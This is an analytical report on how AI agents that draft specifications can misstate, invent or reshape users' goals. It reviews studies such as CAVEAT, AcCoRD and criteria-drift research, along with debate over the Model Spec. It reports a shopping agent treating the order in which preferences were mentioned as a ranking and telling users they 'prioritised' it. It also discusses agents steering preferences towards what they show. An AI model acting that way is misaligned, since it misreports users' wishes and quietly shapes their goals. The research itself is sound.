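Answering questions raised people's acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of faulty answers by 13. It didn't make them noticeably better or worse at telling the two apart.

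They also missed more mistakes in the parts of an answer that the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60 percent of answers with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43 percent when the mistake was in the part it had not asked about. When they did ask for changes, they were less likely to identify the mistake if it was in a part they had discussed. Zheng and colleagues think people may treat a subject as settled once the assistant has asked about it and used their reply.

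But the questions also made the answers fit people's preferences better. Without them, the assistant picked one of two options at random for each part, so someone with a preference on all three would have got what they liked in 1.5 parts on average. With two questions, the average was 2.5. People who had answered questions complained less about taste, and the better fit must have caused some of the extra acceptance. The same problem affects the comparison between mistakes, because answers always matched people's preferences in the parts with questions and matched only by chance in the other part. Zheng and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

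Adding another group could separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting well-fitted answers. The researchers could survey this group's preferences a week earlier, then have the assistant give equally well-fitted answers without asking anything. If these people checked as little as those who had just answered questions, the fit would explain the effect, but if they checked more, the questions would explain it.

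Participants could also accept an answer without wanting everything in it. Someone who overlooked the two-week delivery still wanted the lock within a week, so accepting the answer was a misstatement in the terms used here. The researchers set the requirements, and participants didn't have to live with their choices. People might read more carefully if a late lock would leave their own cat unfed. In 24 percent of the cases where participants later said they had noticed a specific mistake, they had kept the faulty paragraph anyway.

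Joan could miss a conflict even with the requirement she cares about most. Suppose the agent asks where to keep her bank data, and she chooses the phone. The draft then includes "keep all bank data on the phone" and, further down, a nightly backup to the company's server. Because she has already discussed the subject and can see her answer in the draft, she may not look for a line that undermines it.

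### How well people spot a mistake in a draft

People can also read a draft carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-generated assertions about the functions' results, and asked them to judge whether each assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks that something is true and raises an error if it isn't.

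The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is about what they would have achieved by guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function listed the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion kept the repeats, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error.

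Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion also took longer, averaging 123 seconds compared with 97 for those who accepted one. Neither general programming experience nor skill with Python predicted who did better. Martin's three projects may have given him firmer goals than Joan's, but they won't necessarily make him better at noticing when a draft misstates them.

Explanations in ordinary English didn't help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with none. An agent's short summary of a long spec may carry the same risk. If it omits the nightly backup, Joan could be surer of the draft than if she had seen no summary.

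A spec is easier to read than code, so people may do better with a page of goals than these programmers did with assertions. But the programmers had the function in front of them and knew it was correct, while Joan has to compare the draft with her own wishes, some of which she has never put into words. Where she has no settled wish, the draft can't misstate it, and she may form one by approving the draft.

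A follow-up with ten people thinking aloud found that most of the assertions programmers had judged well in the main experiment could be compared with the function piece by piece. An agent could make a spec easier to compare with what Joan said by placing each line beside the words that led to it. "Reduce total monthly spending" would then appear next to her complaint about overdraft fees, making the mismatch easy to see. She could also identify the agent's own ideas, because those lines would have nothing beside them.

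A study of a spreadsheet agent found more encouraging results for agent-written lists. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that guesses what the user wants, shows an editable list of requirements before it starts, and pauses after each major step. Nine of 16 participants used the list, and several said it helped them notice discrepancies they would have missed. Participants understood this agent's work better than an ordinary agent's, but they completed about the same share of the task (53 percent, compared with 50 percent with the ordinary agent).

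The study can't show how much of this came from the list, because the agent also explained its steps and let people go back and try alternatives. One participant said that trusting the agent more made them feel less need to check it thoroughly. If others react the same way, users could stop looking for mistakes even when a tool is good at exposing them.

### Priorities that nobody stated

A person can write an accurate request and still get something else, because the agent has to interpret it. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CAVEAT* with AI agents that bought products in simulated online shops. In one test, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol had to buy a product based on two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop. The request gave neither priority, and the researchers changed only which one was mentioned first.

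When one preference came first, the agent bought the product that did best on it, among those it had looked at, in 45 of 50 attempts. When the researchers swapped the order, it bought the product that did best on the other preference in 41 of 50. Its written reasoning often described whichever preference came first as the user's priority. Li and colleagues call this objective drift.

The shopper's own goal hasn't changed and the request is accurate, but the agent works towards a different goal. The shopper could later adopt that goal. If the agent reports that it chose the lightest laptop "because you prioritised weight", a shopper who had no ranking might accept this, much as people accepted false reports of their political opinions.

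Li and colleagues tried a remedy that resembles a spec. Before shopping, the agent had to write down the requirements, the preferences and only the priorities the user had explicitly stated, and it couldn't change this document afterwards. It also had a tool for checking its decision before buying. On the hardest tasks, which had over 2,000 products each, the two together raised the share of best possible purchases from zero to 80 percent. The share was only 7 percent with the fixed document alone and 67 percent with the checking tool alone.

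The document may still have stopped the agent from inventing priorities. The best product was usually far down the search results, so the score mostly measured whether the agent kept looking. Each task also had one product that was best in every respect the shopper cared about, whereas real shoppers often have to give something up. If a document faithfully leaves two preferences unranked, the agent can't learn from it which one to sacrifice. The agent then has to ask, and a shopper who has never thought about the ranking may work it out on the spot.

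Two of Joan's lines conflict in this way. She wants to keep all bank data on the phone, but she also wants to see each partner's spending separately, so some of her husband's data has to reach her. The privacy line comes first, so an agent that treats the order as a ranking might leave his spending out. If the lines were reversed, it might send both partners' data through a company's server. Joan never decided on the order, which the agent chose when it drafted the page.

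## How goals change when people see results

Joan approved her page of goals before she had seen any of the app. She could say straight away that her bank data should stay on her phone. But she couldn't say how many wrongly sorted purchases she would put up with until she knew how often the app made mistakes and how tedious they were to fix. The agent needed that answer to build the right app, but she couldn't give it until she had an app to judge.

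### An old problem in software

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued that developers have to intertwine the two, rather than finish a specification before they start building. Suppose Joan asks for a warning the moment she goes overdrawn, but the agent finds while building that her bank releases transactions only once a day. She has to change her goal. Or suppose the agent draws her charts with an existing component that can also forecast her balance. She sees a forecast and wants one on the home screen.

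*Weaving together requirements and architecture* (Nuseibeh, 2001) applies the same idea in its "twin peaks" model. Developers alternate between the requirements (what the system should do) and the architecture (how its main parts fit together), adding detail to both as they go. Nuseibeh thinks that developers who finish one before starting the other end up with artificially frozen requirements or an architecture that is hard to adapt to the changes users later want. He makes an exception for well-defined problems and strict contracts. His evidence is experience on industrial projects, which is weaker than a controlled comparison.

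Nuseibeh uses software engineer Barry Boehm's phrase "I'll Know It When I See It" for requirements that emerge only after users have tried a model or prototype. Users might already want something and just have to recognise it, as the phrase suggests, but they might also start to want it when they see it, or lower their hopes to match what the developers have built.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who use language models in real products try a tool for checking a model's outputs. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, in which the model listed the entities, such as companies, mentioned in 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria for a good list, with suggestions from the tool, and graded individual outputs as good or bad. Although they needed criteria to grade the outputs, they also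 had to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this change in people's standards as they judge outputs "criteria drift".

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had a rule that the entities should be proper nouns. At first they marked an output as bad if any entity wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and began to wonder whether the model should take names from hashtags at all, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

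One of the two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule twice mentioned giving an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Those grades didn't reflect what the person thought of the outputs, and they made the person's standards look steadier than they were. A checking tool that learned from them could have picked up a standard the person no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs, and a new model produces different outputs. They may be right, but the participants had no use for these lists of entities. Someone who needed to find every company mentioned in customer complaints would probably have started with a firmer view about proper nouns.

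### Why a standard might change

The two participants who changed "all" to "most" may have had different reasons. One may have wanted a useful summary of each tweet all along and realised that "all proper nouns" was a poor way of saying so. In that case, "most" described the goal more accurately. Or a participant may have had no view about stray common nouns until some appeared, in which case part of the goal formed only then. Someone else might still want only proper nouns but lower their standard to fit what the model can do. For that person, "most" describes what they would accept from this model rather than what they want.

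Showing people outputs from a better model would help to tell these possibilities apart. People who had only lowered their standard should go back to "all" when they see outputs that contain only proper nouns. To separate discovery from formation, researchers could adapt the test described earlier for Plott's hypothesis by randomly varying which outputs people see first and checking whether their criteria later converge. Shankar and colleagues were exploring how people used a tool and ran neither test.

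*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to this report's question because it collected criteria both before and after people saw outputs. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs read requests to an AI system, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good reply. They then read three replies from different models and revised their criteria or added new ones.

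Some of the additions look like goals people already held. When a reply recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against both. She also had a rule against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so she was probably applying an old view to diets she hadn't thought to list. Other additions copied features of the replies. One reply opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, and a dietitian added a rule that replies should say right away whether a food is ideal. Before seeing replies, none of the ten experts wrote a criterion about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8.

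Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or something more like overfitting, where a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. An expert may ask for bulleted lists only because one of the three replies they saw happened to look good with them. The researchers leave the question open, and their design can't settle it, because everyone saw the same three replies and nobody spent the extra time thinking without them. Bond's students added several objectives after only a warning that their lists were incomplete.

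The dietitians also wrote fewer criteria of some kinds after seeing the replies. For example, the average number of criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete replies may have narrowed people's attention. But the later figure counts only new and revised criteria, so it may be lower because the dietitians didn't need to repeat criteria they had already written.

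Some apparent drift may just be noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared both times, which the participants didn't know in advance. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could have been chance. Individual ratings moved around much more. The standard error of a single rating was about 1.585 points, so the difference between two ratings has to exceed

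1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before we can be 95 percent confident that a particular researcher's opinion changed. Meanwhile, the importance that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that people judge inconsistently than that their standards move in any direction. If Joan calls a prototype "fine" on Monday and "cluttered" on Thursday, the agent should ask her again before it rewrites her goals. Noise is a less likely explanation for the proper-noun rule, because both participants deliberately wanted to change it.

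### Developing rules and examples together

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool for people who are still working out their rules. They asked 16 participants to write instructions for an AI moderator that would allow criticism in online comments but block things like personal attacks. The tool proposed borderline comments, and participants explained what the moderator had got wrong. It then generated similar comments for them to label and suggested changes to the instructions. The tool also added every labelled comment to a set of tests. Participants did a similar task with a plain editor, where they had to think up test comments themselves.

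After up to ten minutes with each version, participants labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well a model following each person's instructions matched that person's labels. The score penalises both missed problems and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.69 with the new tool and 0.56 with the plain editor. Nine participants put concrete examples in their instructions with the new tool, compared with two with the editor.

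The new tool may have raised the score by bringing the instructions closer to what people wanted, which is the more obvious explanation, or by moving people's own views towards the instructions as they worked through more of the moderator's decisions. Participants labelled the 20 comments only after writing their instructions, and by then those with the new tool had built up about 14 test comments, compared with 8 for those with the editor.

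Lee and Kahng's simulations suggest that better instructions, as well as changes in people's views, explain the improvement. They ran the tool with simulated users whose policies never changed, so any gain had to come from better instructions, and accuracy still rose from 0.41 to 0.59 over seven rounds. To measure how far the real participants' views moved, the researchers would also have needed labels from before the task, but labelling comments would itself have started people thinking about their policy.

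### Benchmarks for preferences that users don't state

Designers of benchmarks for AI agents have to decide in advance what the user wants so that they can score the agent. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's preferences as fixed but hidden from the agent. A simulated traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but gladly accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. The original request rules those restaurants out. The agent can ask the traveller questions or show possible plans, with at most ten answers or reactions in total, and then revises the request. A separate planner, which has no contact with the traveller, looks for a trip that fits the revised request.

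The simulated traveller has a formula, *U*, that scores every possible trip and lets a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. The traveller accepts a trip *p* if it meets one non-negotiable condition and

*U*(*p*) ≥ *U*(*p*₀) − 0.05

where *p*₀ is the best trip that the original request allows. The researchers therefore know exactly which trips the traveller would accept, including those the agent never shows. The table gives results for 88 travel tasks, with the same AI model doing the revising whenever an agent was involved. The middle column gives more weight to trips the traveller felt strongly about.

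| Change to the request | Share of acceptable trips it allowed | How often the planner found an acceptable trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12% |
| Agent asked questions, then revised | 10% | 22% |
| Agent checked plans itself, then revised | 23% | 19% |
| Agent showed pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 29% | 26% |
| Agent showed plans outside the request, one at a time | 44% | 35% |
| Researchers added a trade-off the traveller would accept | 54% | 55% |

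Showing plans worked better than asking questions. Real people often can't say how much lower a rating they would accept until they know what they would get in return. But when agents could choose what to do, they showed plans in only about a tenth of their actions. Agents that showed plans one at a time also allowed many trips the traveller would reject, which is partly why they did worse than the researchers' version.

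To test the simulated traveller, twenty people chose between plans on behalf of a traveller described to them. Their individual choices matched the simulation's 76 percent of the time, so the simulation's formula seems a reasonable model of how people apply somebody else's preferences. However, the researchers acknowledge that real users may form or change their own preferences as they see options.

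*AcCoRD*, the set of tests with the carbon-fibre running shoes, is designed to include preferences that form along the way. It has 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, also with a simulated user. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, satisfied about 80 percent of the firm preferences that users held but hadn't mentioned. It satisfied only 23 percent of the "triggered" preferences, which users express only after the agent mentions a relevant feature. In the travel tasks, the figures were 88 and 65 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may well do better. The 23 percent figure is also based on only about 35 triggered preferences.

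A more serious problem is that the simulated user's instructions contain these preferences from the start and say to reveal them only if the agent brings up the right detail, so the user behaves like someone withholding a preference they already have. In one sample task, a traveller refuses to fly with any of three airlines but won't say so until the agent mentions the relevant information. A real traveller would almost certainly have had that preference already. In another, a shopper wants protein powder in a 19-serving pack but doesn't say so until the agent names that size, although few people would form a wish for exactly 19 servings. Because the same kind of script covers both the discovery and the formation of preferences, the scores can't distinguish them.

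The simulated user also didn't always follow its script. In checks, it revealed a triggered preference in only 78 percent of the shopping cases where it should have, and 75 percent of the travel cases. An agent could therefore mention the right feature and still lose the point because the user didn't reveal the preference.

Both benchmarks reward agents for finding a preference that the designers chose beforehand. A real runner who sees a shoe with a carbon-fibre plate may want the plate, but might have wanted extra cushioning if the agent had shown a different shoe first. The simulated runner wants the plate whichever shoe the agent shows first. An agent could therefore steer people towards whatever it shows and lose no points, as long as it also found the scripted preference.

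### Spec first or prototype first

Imagine two versions of Joan who want the same budgeting app. Neither has thought about how accurately it should sort her purchases.

The first Joan writes a spec before she sees a prototype. She writes "sort every purchase correctly" because it doesn't occur to her to allow mistakes. To guarantee correct sorting, the agent builds a prototype that makes her confirm each purchase, which takes ten minutes every evening. She finds this tedious, but the prototype matches her spec, so she accepts it and never sees the faster version she might have preferred.

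The second Joan starts with a prototype the agent builds from a one-sentence request. It sorts her purchases automatically and gets about one in ten wrong. She corrects a few, decides this must be normal, and writes "sort at least 90 percent correctly". Like the people who relaxed their rule about proper nouns, she has fitted her standard to what she saw. She also asks for pie charts because the prototype has them, and forgets about overdraft warnings because it doesn't. If the prototype keeps her bank data on a company's server, moving the data to her phone may mean rebuilding most of the app. She may accept the server even though she still wants the data on her phone, which is the danger Nuseibeh saw in choosing an architecture too early.

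Suppose that either Joan would settle on 95 percent accuracy if she tried enough apps. Each now gets one chance to revise her target, *t*, but the first figure she came across, *a*, still influences her:

*t* = (1 − *w*) × 95 + *w* × *a*

Here *w* is the strength of that influence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If *w* is 0.6, the Joan who started from 100 percent ends up with a target of 98, and the Joan who started from 90 ends up with 92, both of which would look sensible in writing.

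The influence may differ in strength between specs and prototypes. A sentence is easy to edit, but people tend to stand by what they have written down. A prototype lets Joan experience the effects of a wrong answer, but it doesn't show her the designs the agent didn't build. To compare the two, researchers could randomly vary the starting figure within each order. Some people would start with a draft spec that sets a target of 100 percent accuracy and others with one that sets 90. Two more groups would start with prototypes that differ by the same amount. Everyone would then try the same apps and revise their targets. If the two spec groups ended up 6 points apart, *w* would be 0.6 for specs. The gap between the prototype groups would give *w* for prototypes in the same way. This would work even if Joan didn't already have a settled target of 95.

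Berry and Wing (1984) observed that developers had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. They point out that in both cases the final build is the second time someone thinks carefully about the problem, and they suggest that this may matter more to success than which method is used. If the agent both drafts Joan's page and builds her prototype, she may miss out on that benefit, because she may not have thought carefully about the problem even once.

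The best time to write goals may also depend on the person. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs, so that they draw on professional standards, and that lay users develop theirs while trying the product. On that advice, Martin should specify overnight stock updates before he sees a screen, but try automatic ordering before he decides whether he wants it. Joan could write down her wishes about bank data and overdraft fees on the first day and leave the accuracy target blank. The agent could then let her try manual and automatic sorting for a week each, so that she would know what she was giving up with either choice.

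## How much authority a written specification should have

Even if the agent leaves Joan's accuracy target blank, it has to build something from the lines she has approved. Those lines were added to her page in five different ways, and how much weight each deserves depends on why anyone should follow a specification at all.

### Why follow a specification?

A written specification is evidence of what someone wants, and other evidence can outweigh it. If Joan writes that she wants to spend less but complains only about overdraft fees, her complaints are the better guide to what she wants.

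A specification can also be a decision that the person was entitled to make. If a homeowner tells her painter to paint the hall green, he should paint it green, even if she chose the colour at random. He may be right that she would be happier with white, but it's her hall. The law treats an advance refusal of medical treatment in much the same way, since a valid refusal stands even if the doctors think it unwise.

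Finally, other people may need a fixed text to rely on, and for that purpose it is more important that they all have the same text than that the text is right. Martin's supplier sets a price for overnight stock updates, and his shop managers plan their shifts around those updates. If the supplier decided, without telling anyone, that Martin would by now prefer live counts and built those instead, the managers would have the wrong staff in the wrong places, and nobody could say whose fault it was.

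Formation weakens a specification most as evidence of what someone wants. When Joan approved the line about saving 10 percent, her approval couldn't show what she had wanted beforehand, because she had wanted nothing in particular. A month later there is good evidence that she wants to save, but it comes from her payday transfers. The line's authority as her decision may be unaffected, since it's her money and people often make good decisions about things they had no view on an hour earlier, such as which weekend to get married. The need for a fixed text also hardly changes, because someone testing whether the app moves the right amount has to know the figure, wherever it came from.

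| Line on Joan's page | How it arose | Evidence of an earlier goal | Hers to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all bank data on the phone | Recording | Good | Yes |
| Reduce total monthly spending | Misstatement | Misleading | Yes, but she meant something else |
| Put 10 percent of income into savings | Formation | None | Yes |
| Show each partner's spending separately | Alteration | Misleading | Only partly, because it exposes her husband's spending |
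| Send a summary every Sunday | Passing answer | None | Yes, though she hardly cares |

A decision also has authority only over what the person decided. Someone who skims a spec hasn't decided anything about the lines she missed, although she may have decided to leave them to the agent. Dworkin's case for following a directive has the same limit if a clinic's form supplied the answer. The need for a fixed text also depends on how many people rely on it. Martin's managers have a strong need for one, but someone building an app for herself has little, because she can change her mind without upsetting anyone's plans.

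### How writing can improve a goal

Some philosophers think formation can be an achievement, not just a defect that a specification may have and still keep its authority. Charles Taylor, in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), argues that when people put a vague concern into words, the words partly shape the concern. He gives the example of a man fighting obesity who sees his struggle as a matter of dignity. If someone persuades him that it's only about which choice will bring more satisfaction overall, the struggle changes, because the way he understood his cravings was part of what he was struggling with.

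Taylor thinks some descriptions are better than others, since people can describe their concerns badly or deceive themselves about them. Joan has worried about money for years. She might put this as "I want to be richer" or as "I don't want a bill to catch me out". Only the second fits what has been keeping her awake, and once she has said it, she can see that an emergency fund would help. She already had a settled concern, and finding the right words gave her a settled goal.

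Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) argues against the old view that people can reason only about how to reach their goals, and never about the goals themselves. Eugene Garver, reviewing the book, illustrates its argument with someone who first wants national security, which is largely beyond his control, and comes to value acting courageously for its own sake. This person has made a vague end specific enough to act on. Another person wants to be a doctor until she learns what that involves, and then replaces that goal with law, which she thinks is better. Both changed their goals by working out what to do.

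The abstract of Richardson's earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, raises the problem of how to make a goal specific without doing so arbitrarily. A person's other ends bear on the answer, and they may conflict. For Joan, 10 percent is arbitrary if she accepts it because the agent proposed it. It is less arbitrary if she works out that saving this much would cover a month's expenses in about a year, but would mean giving up two restaurant meals a month and paying off the car loan more slowly. She might still have settled on 8 or 12 percent, but she would have reasons to reject 2 or 40.

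Richardson also denies that general principles always have more authority than particular judgements. According to Garver, he thinks some of the firmest judgements people make are quite concrete. This helps when a written goal conflicts with someone's reaction to a case. For example, Joan's page includes the general aim of reducing her spending, but she is certain that the app should have warned her last Tuesday before her electricity bill bounced. Her judgement about Tuesday is a good reason to rewrite the general aim.

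Garver finds most of this convincing but thinks Richardson is too quick to treat resistance to reasoning about ends as a philosophical mistake. He reads John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as resisting it partly to protect people from having to defend their ways of life in public. A form with a compulsory box for reasons requires people to do that. Joan and her husband had been happy not to track who spent what, and they owed no one an explanation. A form that accepted "because I want to" would not have required one.

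### When someone else designs the form

Taylor and Richardson describe people who work out their own goals, but Joan worked out hers with a draft from an agent. Suppose a bank supplies that agent and earns money from savings accounts. The bank could choose which worry comes first on the form, what figure appears in the draft and which account receives the money. Joan might still feel she had discovered what she wanted.

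In Halpern's larger trial of advance directives, the form determined about a quarter of the answers people returned. If the bank's form had the same effect on a million customers, it would determine the answers of about 260,000 of them, and no customer could tell from her own form whether she was among them. But the bank can't avoid influencing customers by removing its suggestions, because people given a blank page leave out much of what matters to them.

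A more realistic standard would allow a form to create a goal if the person could see the alternatives, would still endorse the goal after learning how it arose, and can revise it. Each condition rules out some bad cases but is weaker than it sounds.

Requiring visible alternatives would rule out a savings page that offers only the bank's account. But Halpern's forms listed every option, and patients still followed the pre-ticked choices. The designer also chooses the range. If Joan sees 10, 20 and 30 percent, 20 looks moderate, but it would look extreme if the other options were 5 and 10. The condition should therefore require at least one serious alternative, including having no savings goal, and the form should show each option's costs as prominently as its benefits. The condition is for designers who control what people see and may gain from what they choose. It would be too strict as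 a rule for life in general. A girl who decides to learn the cello after hearing one at a concert hasn't compared it with other instruments, and there's nothing wrong with her goal.

Requiring endorsement would rule out goals that depend on deception. A woman who defends a political opinion because she thinks she gave it earlier loses that reason when she learns that a researcher switched her answer. However, people can let an answer stand without endorsing it, as some of Halpern's patients may have done after learning about the ticks. A better test would be to ask about the specific influence and make it easy to change the answer. The agent could tell Joan, "I suggested 10 percent because it's in my template. Would you have picked another figure?" She may reply that she definitely wants to save but doesn't care about the number, in which case only the goal of saving has passed the test.

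The right to revise a goal does little for someone who doesn't notice that her wishes have changed, as most people in Sharman's study of medical preferences didn't. Revising can also become too expensive, for example if it means rebuilding an app that Joan has used for six months. Patients lose the right to revise when they lose capacity, so a form that creates goals for that situation needs to meet the other conditions especially well.

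Ellen and Ruth, whose directives were ticked differently, could both meet all three conditions. Both saw the options, and suppose both would have stood by their answers and could have changed them for years. Each then has a legitimate goal, even though they would have had each other's goals if a receptionist had swapped their clipboards. But if the clinic gives everybody Ellen's form, it steers hundreds of patients in one direction, and interviewing any single patient won't reveal this. The clinic should have to justify its choice of default separately, with a reason it would be willing to print on the form.

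### What the word "requirement" does

Readers may give a written goal more authority than it deserves because of how it is worded. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) reports two experiments in which people designed a health and fitness app on paper from the same 25 statements. Some participants received the statements as "ideas", such as "The system might measure calorie intake". Others received them as "requirements", with "shall" in place of "might".

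In the first experiment, 42 postgraduates at Lancaster University each received a list of either ideas or requirements, assigned at random. In the second, 34 postgraduates at the University of Oulu received either the same list of ideas or a list of requirements sorted into five levels of priority. Everyone had an hour to design. Expert judges, who didn't know which list a designer had received, then scored the designs from 1 to 5. Afterwards, the designers rated how important the statements had been in guiding their work.

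| | Originality | Practicality | Importance of the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 | 3.14 |
| Lancaster, requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 | 4.10 |
| Oulu, ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 | 2.29 |
| Oulu, prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.94 |

At Lancaster, 12 of the 21 designs based on ideas scored 4 or 5 for originality, compared with 1 of the 21 based on requirements. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014) had already reported this difference, and the later paper scored the same designs for practicality. Of the designs based on requirements, 11 scored 4 or 5 for practicality, compared with 5 of those based on ideas. So the stronger wording didn't make the designs worse overall. A hospital buying a drug-dispensing system would probably choose the more practical design.

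Mohanani and colleagues describe the lists as the same content in different words, but "might" and "shall" don't mean the same thing. A designer who treats "shall" as binding has understood it correctly. The problem is that the writer may have had no good reason to use "shall", because the client was unsure or had made up an answer on the spot. Mohanani and colleagues similarly conclude that labelling a fleeting preference a requirement makes it look more important and more certain than it is.

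The designers were mostly in their twenties and new to health apps, and the groups were small. The two experiments also took place in different countries with different judges, so comparing them can't show whether adding priorities makes any further difference.

In a follow-up study, *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (2021), Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues examined how designers talk about requirements they ought to doubt. They gave the prioritised list to 21 pairs, drawn from 18 professionals and 24 students. They had compiled the list to make people sceptical, and many of its requirements were inconsistent, overcomplicated or badly thought out. Pairs accepted a requirement without discussion 178 times and questioned one only 4 times, with all 4 instances coming from two pairs. Only one pair wanted to consult the client about unclear requirements.

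More experienced developers showed more of this uncritical behaviour. Every pair had the "shall" wording, so the study can't show that the wording caused their acceptance. Moving on may also have been sensible, since the pairs had an hour to finish and no client in the room.

Joan's agent could repeat the pattern on her page. She picked Sunday because she had to pick something. Once the page contains "The system shall send a summary every Sunday", a second agent that writes the code can't tell that she would be just as happy without it. Both experiments used human designers, so they don't show how strongly an AI agent would react to the same words.

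### What AI agents should treat as the goal

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The revision makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users direct a model's work within limits set by OpenAI and the app's developers, and the new Spec describes how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what users want.

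If Joan's words have authority because they usually show what she values, an agent may sometimes have reason to doubt them, even when they are clear. But the Spec also protects her right to decide. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that only follows instructions literally will fail in cases the user didn't foresee, while a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. If GPT expects a user to regret an angry email, it can raise the concern and help her think, but it shouldn't act as though she had already changed her mind.

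This seems right, but it leaves the hard part to judgement. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is at best a proxy for what matters to them. They also doubt that every value trades off against every other at a fixed rate. Joan may care about privacy and about fairness in her marriage, yet there may be no fact about how much of one she would give up for the other. An agent that scores each line and maximises the total would be inventing that fact. Tan and colleagues accept such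 scoring for narrow tasks where people are willing to make these trades. They propose that a general assistant instead aim to behave as a good assistant should, by standards that everyone affected has a say in.

A good human assistant who read Joan's page would notice the line about her husband's spending and ask whether he knew about it. An agent that aims only to satisfy Joan's preferences has no reason to ask. But the proposal still requires someone to decide what a good assistant would do, and people disagree about whether one would question her savings goal or get on with the job. If the company that sells the agent sets that standard alone, its customers have only replaced one designer's choices with another's.

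Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same evidence of constructed preferences and conclude that asking people what they want is itself an intervention. Because an AI system can't avoid influencing its users' preferences, they want rules about that influence. They separate what the AI does from how options are presented and questions asked, which designers and institutions control. Under that division, the agent is responsible for how it handles Joan's reply about savings, and the company for putting 10 percent in the template.

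One of their proposed rules is reflective endorsement. Let *τ* be everything that happens between Joan and the agent, and *θ*ₜ what she cares about at the end. The rule limits her dissatisfaction when she looks back:

*D*(*τ*; *θ*ₜ) ≤ *ε*

Here *D* is how much she would prefer some readily available change to what happened, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the rule permits. Suppose *ε* is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Joan now likes separate spending and puts her dissatisfaction at 1, so the agent passes. Before she saw the draft, she and her husband would have put it at 8. The rule uses the standards Joan holds after the agent has helped change them, so an agent that changed her thoroughly enough would always pass.

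The rule could also require the earlier Joan's approval. That would allow the savings goal, since it contradicted no view she held, and block separate spending. But it would also block many changes for the better, such as a smoker coming to want to quit. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar criterion from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which permits only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, so a cautious system would usually do nothing. Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran want limits on manipulation and on conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments. Their paper sketches the problem, and all of these limits depend on quantities that nobody can observe directly.

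People who want agents to stick to the text can fairly reply that an agent allowed to go beyond Joan's words has to guess what she wants. She can correct a wrong line on her page, but she can't inspect a guess that the agent never wrote down. Shopping agents have already treated the order in which someone mentioned two preferences as a ranking. If an agent guesses that Joan wants something, builds it and tells her that it suits her, she may come to want it without having seen an alternative. The guess will then seem to have been right all along. A fixed text doesn't prevent bad goals, but it keeps the agent from adding more without telling her.

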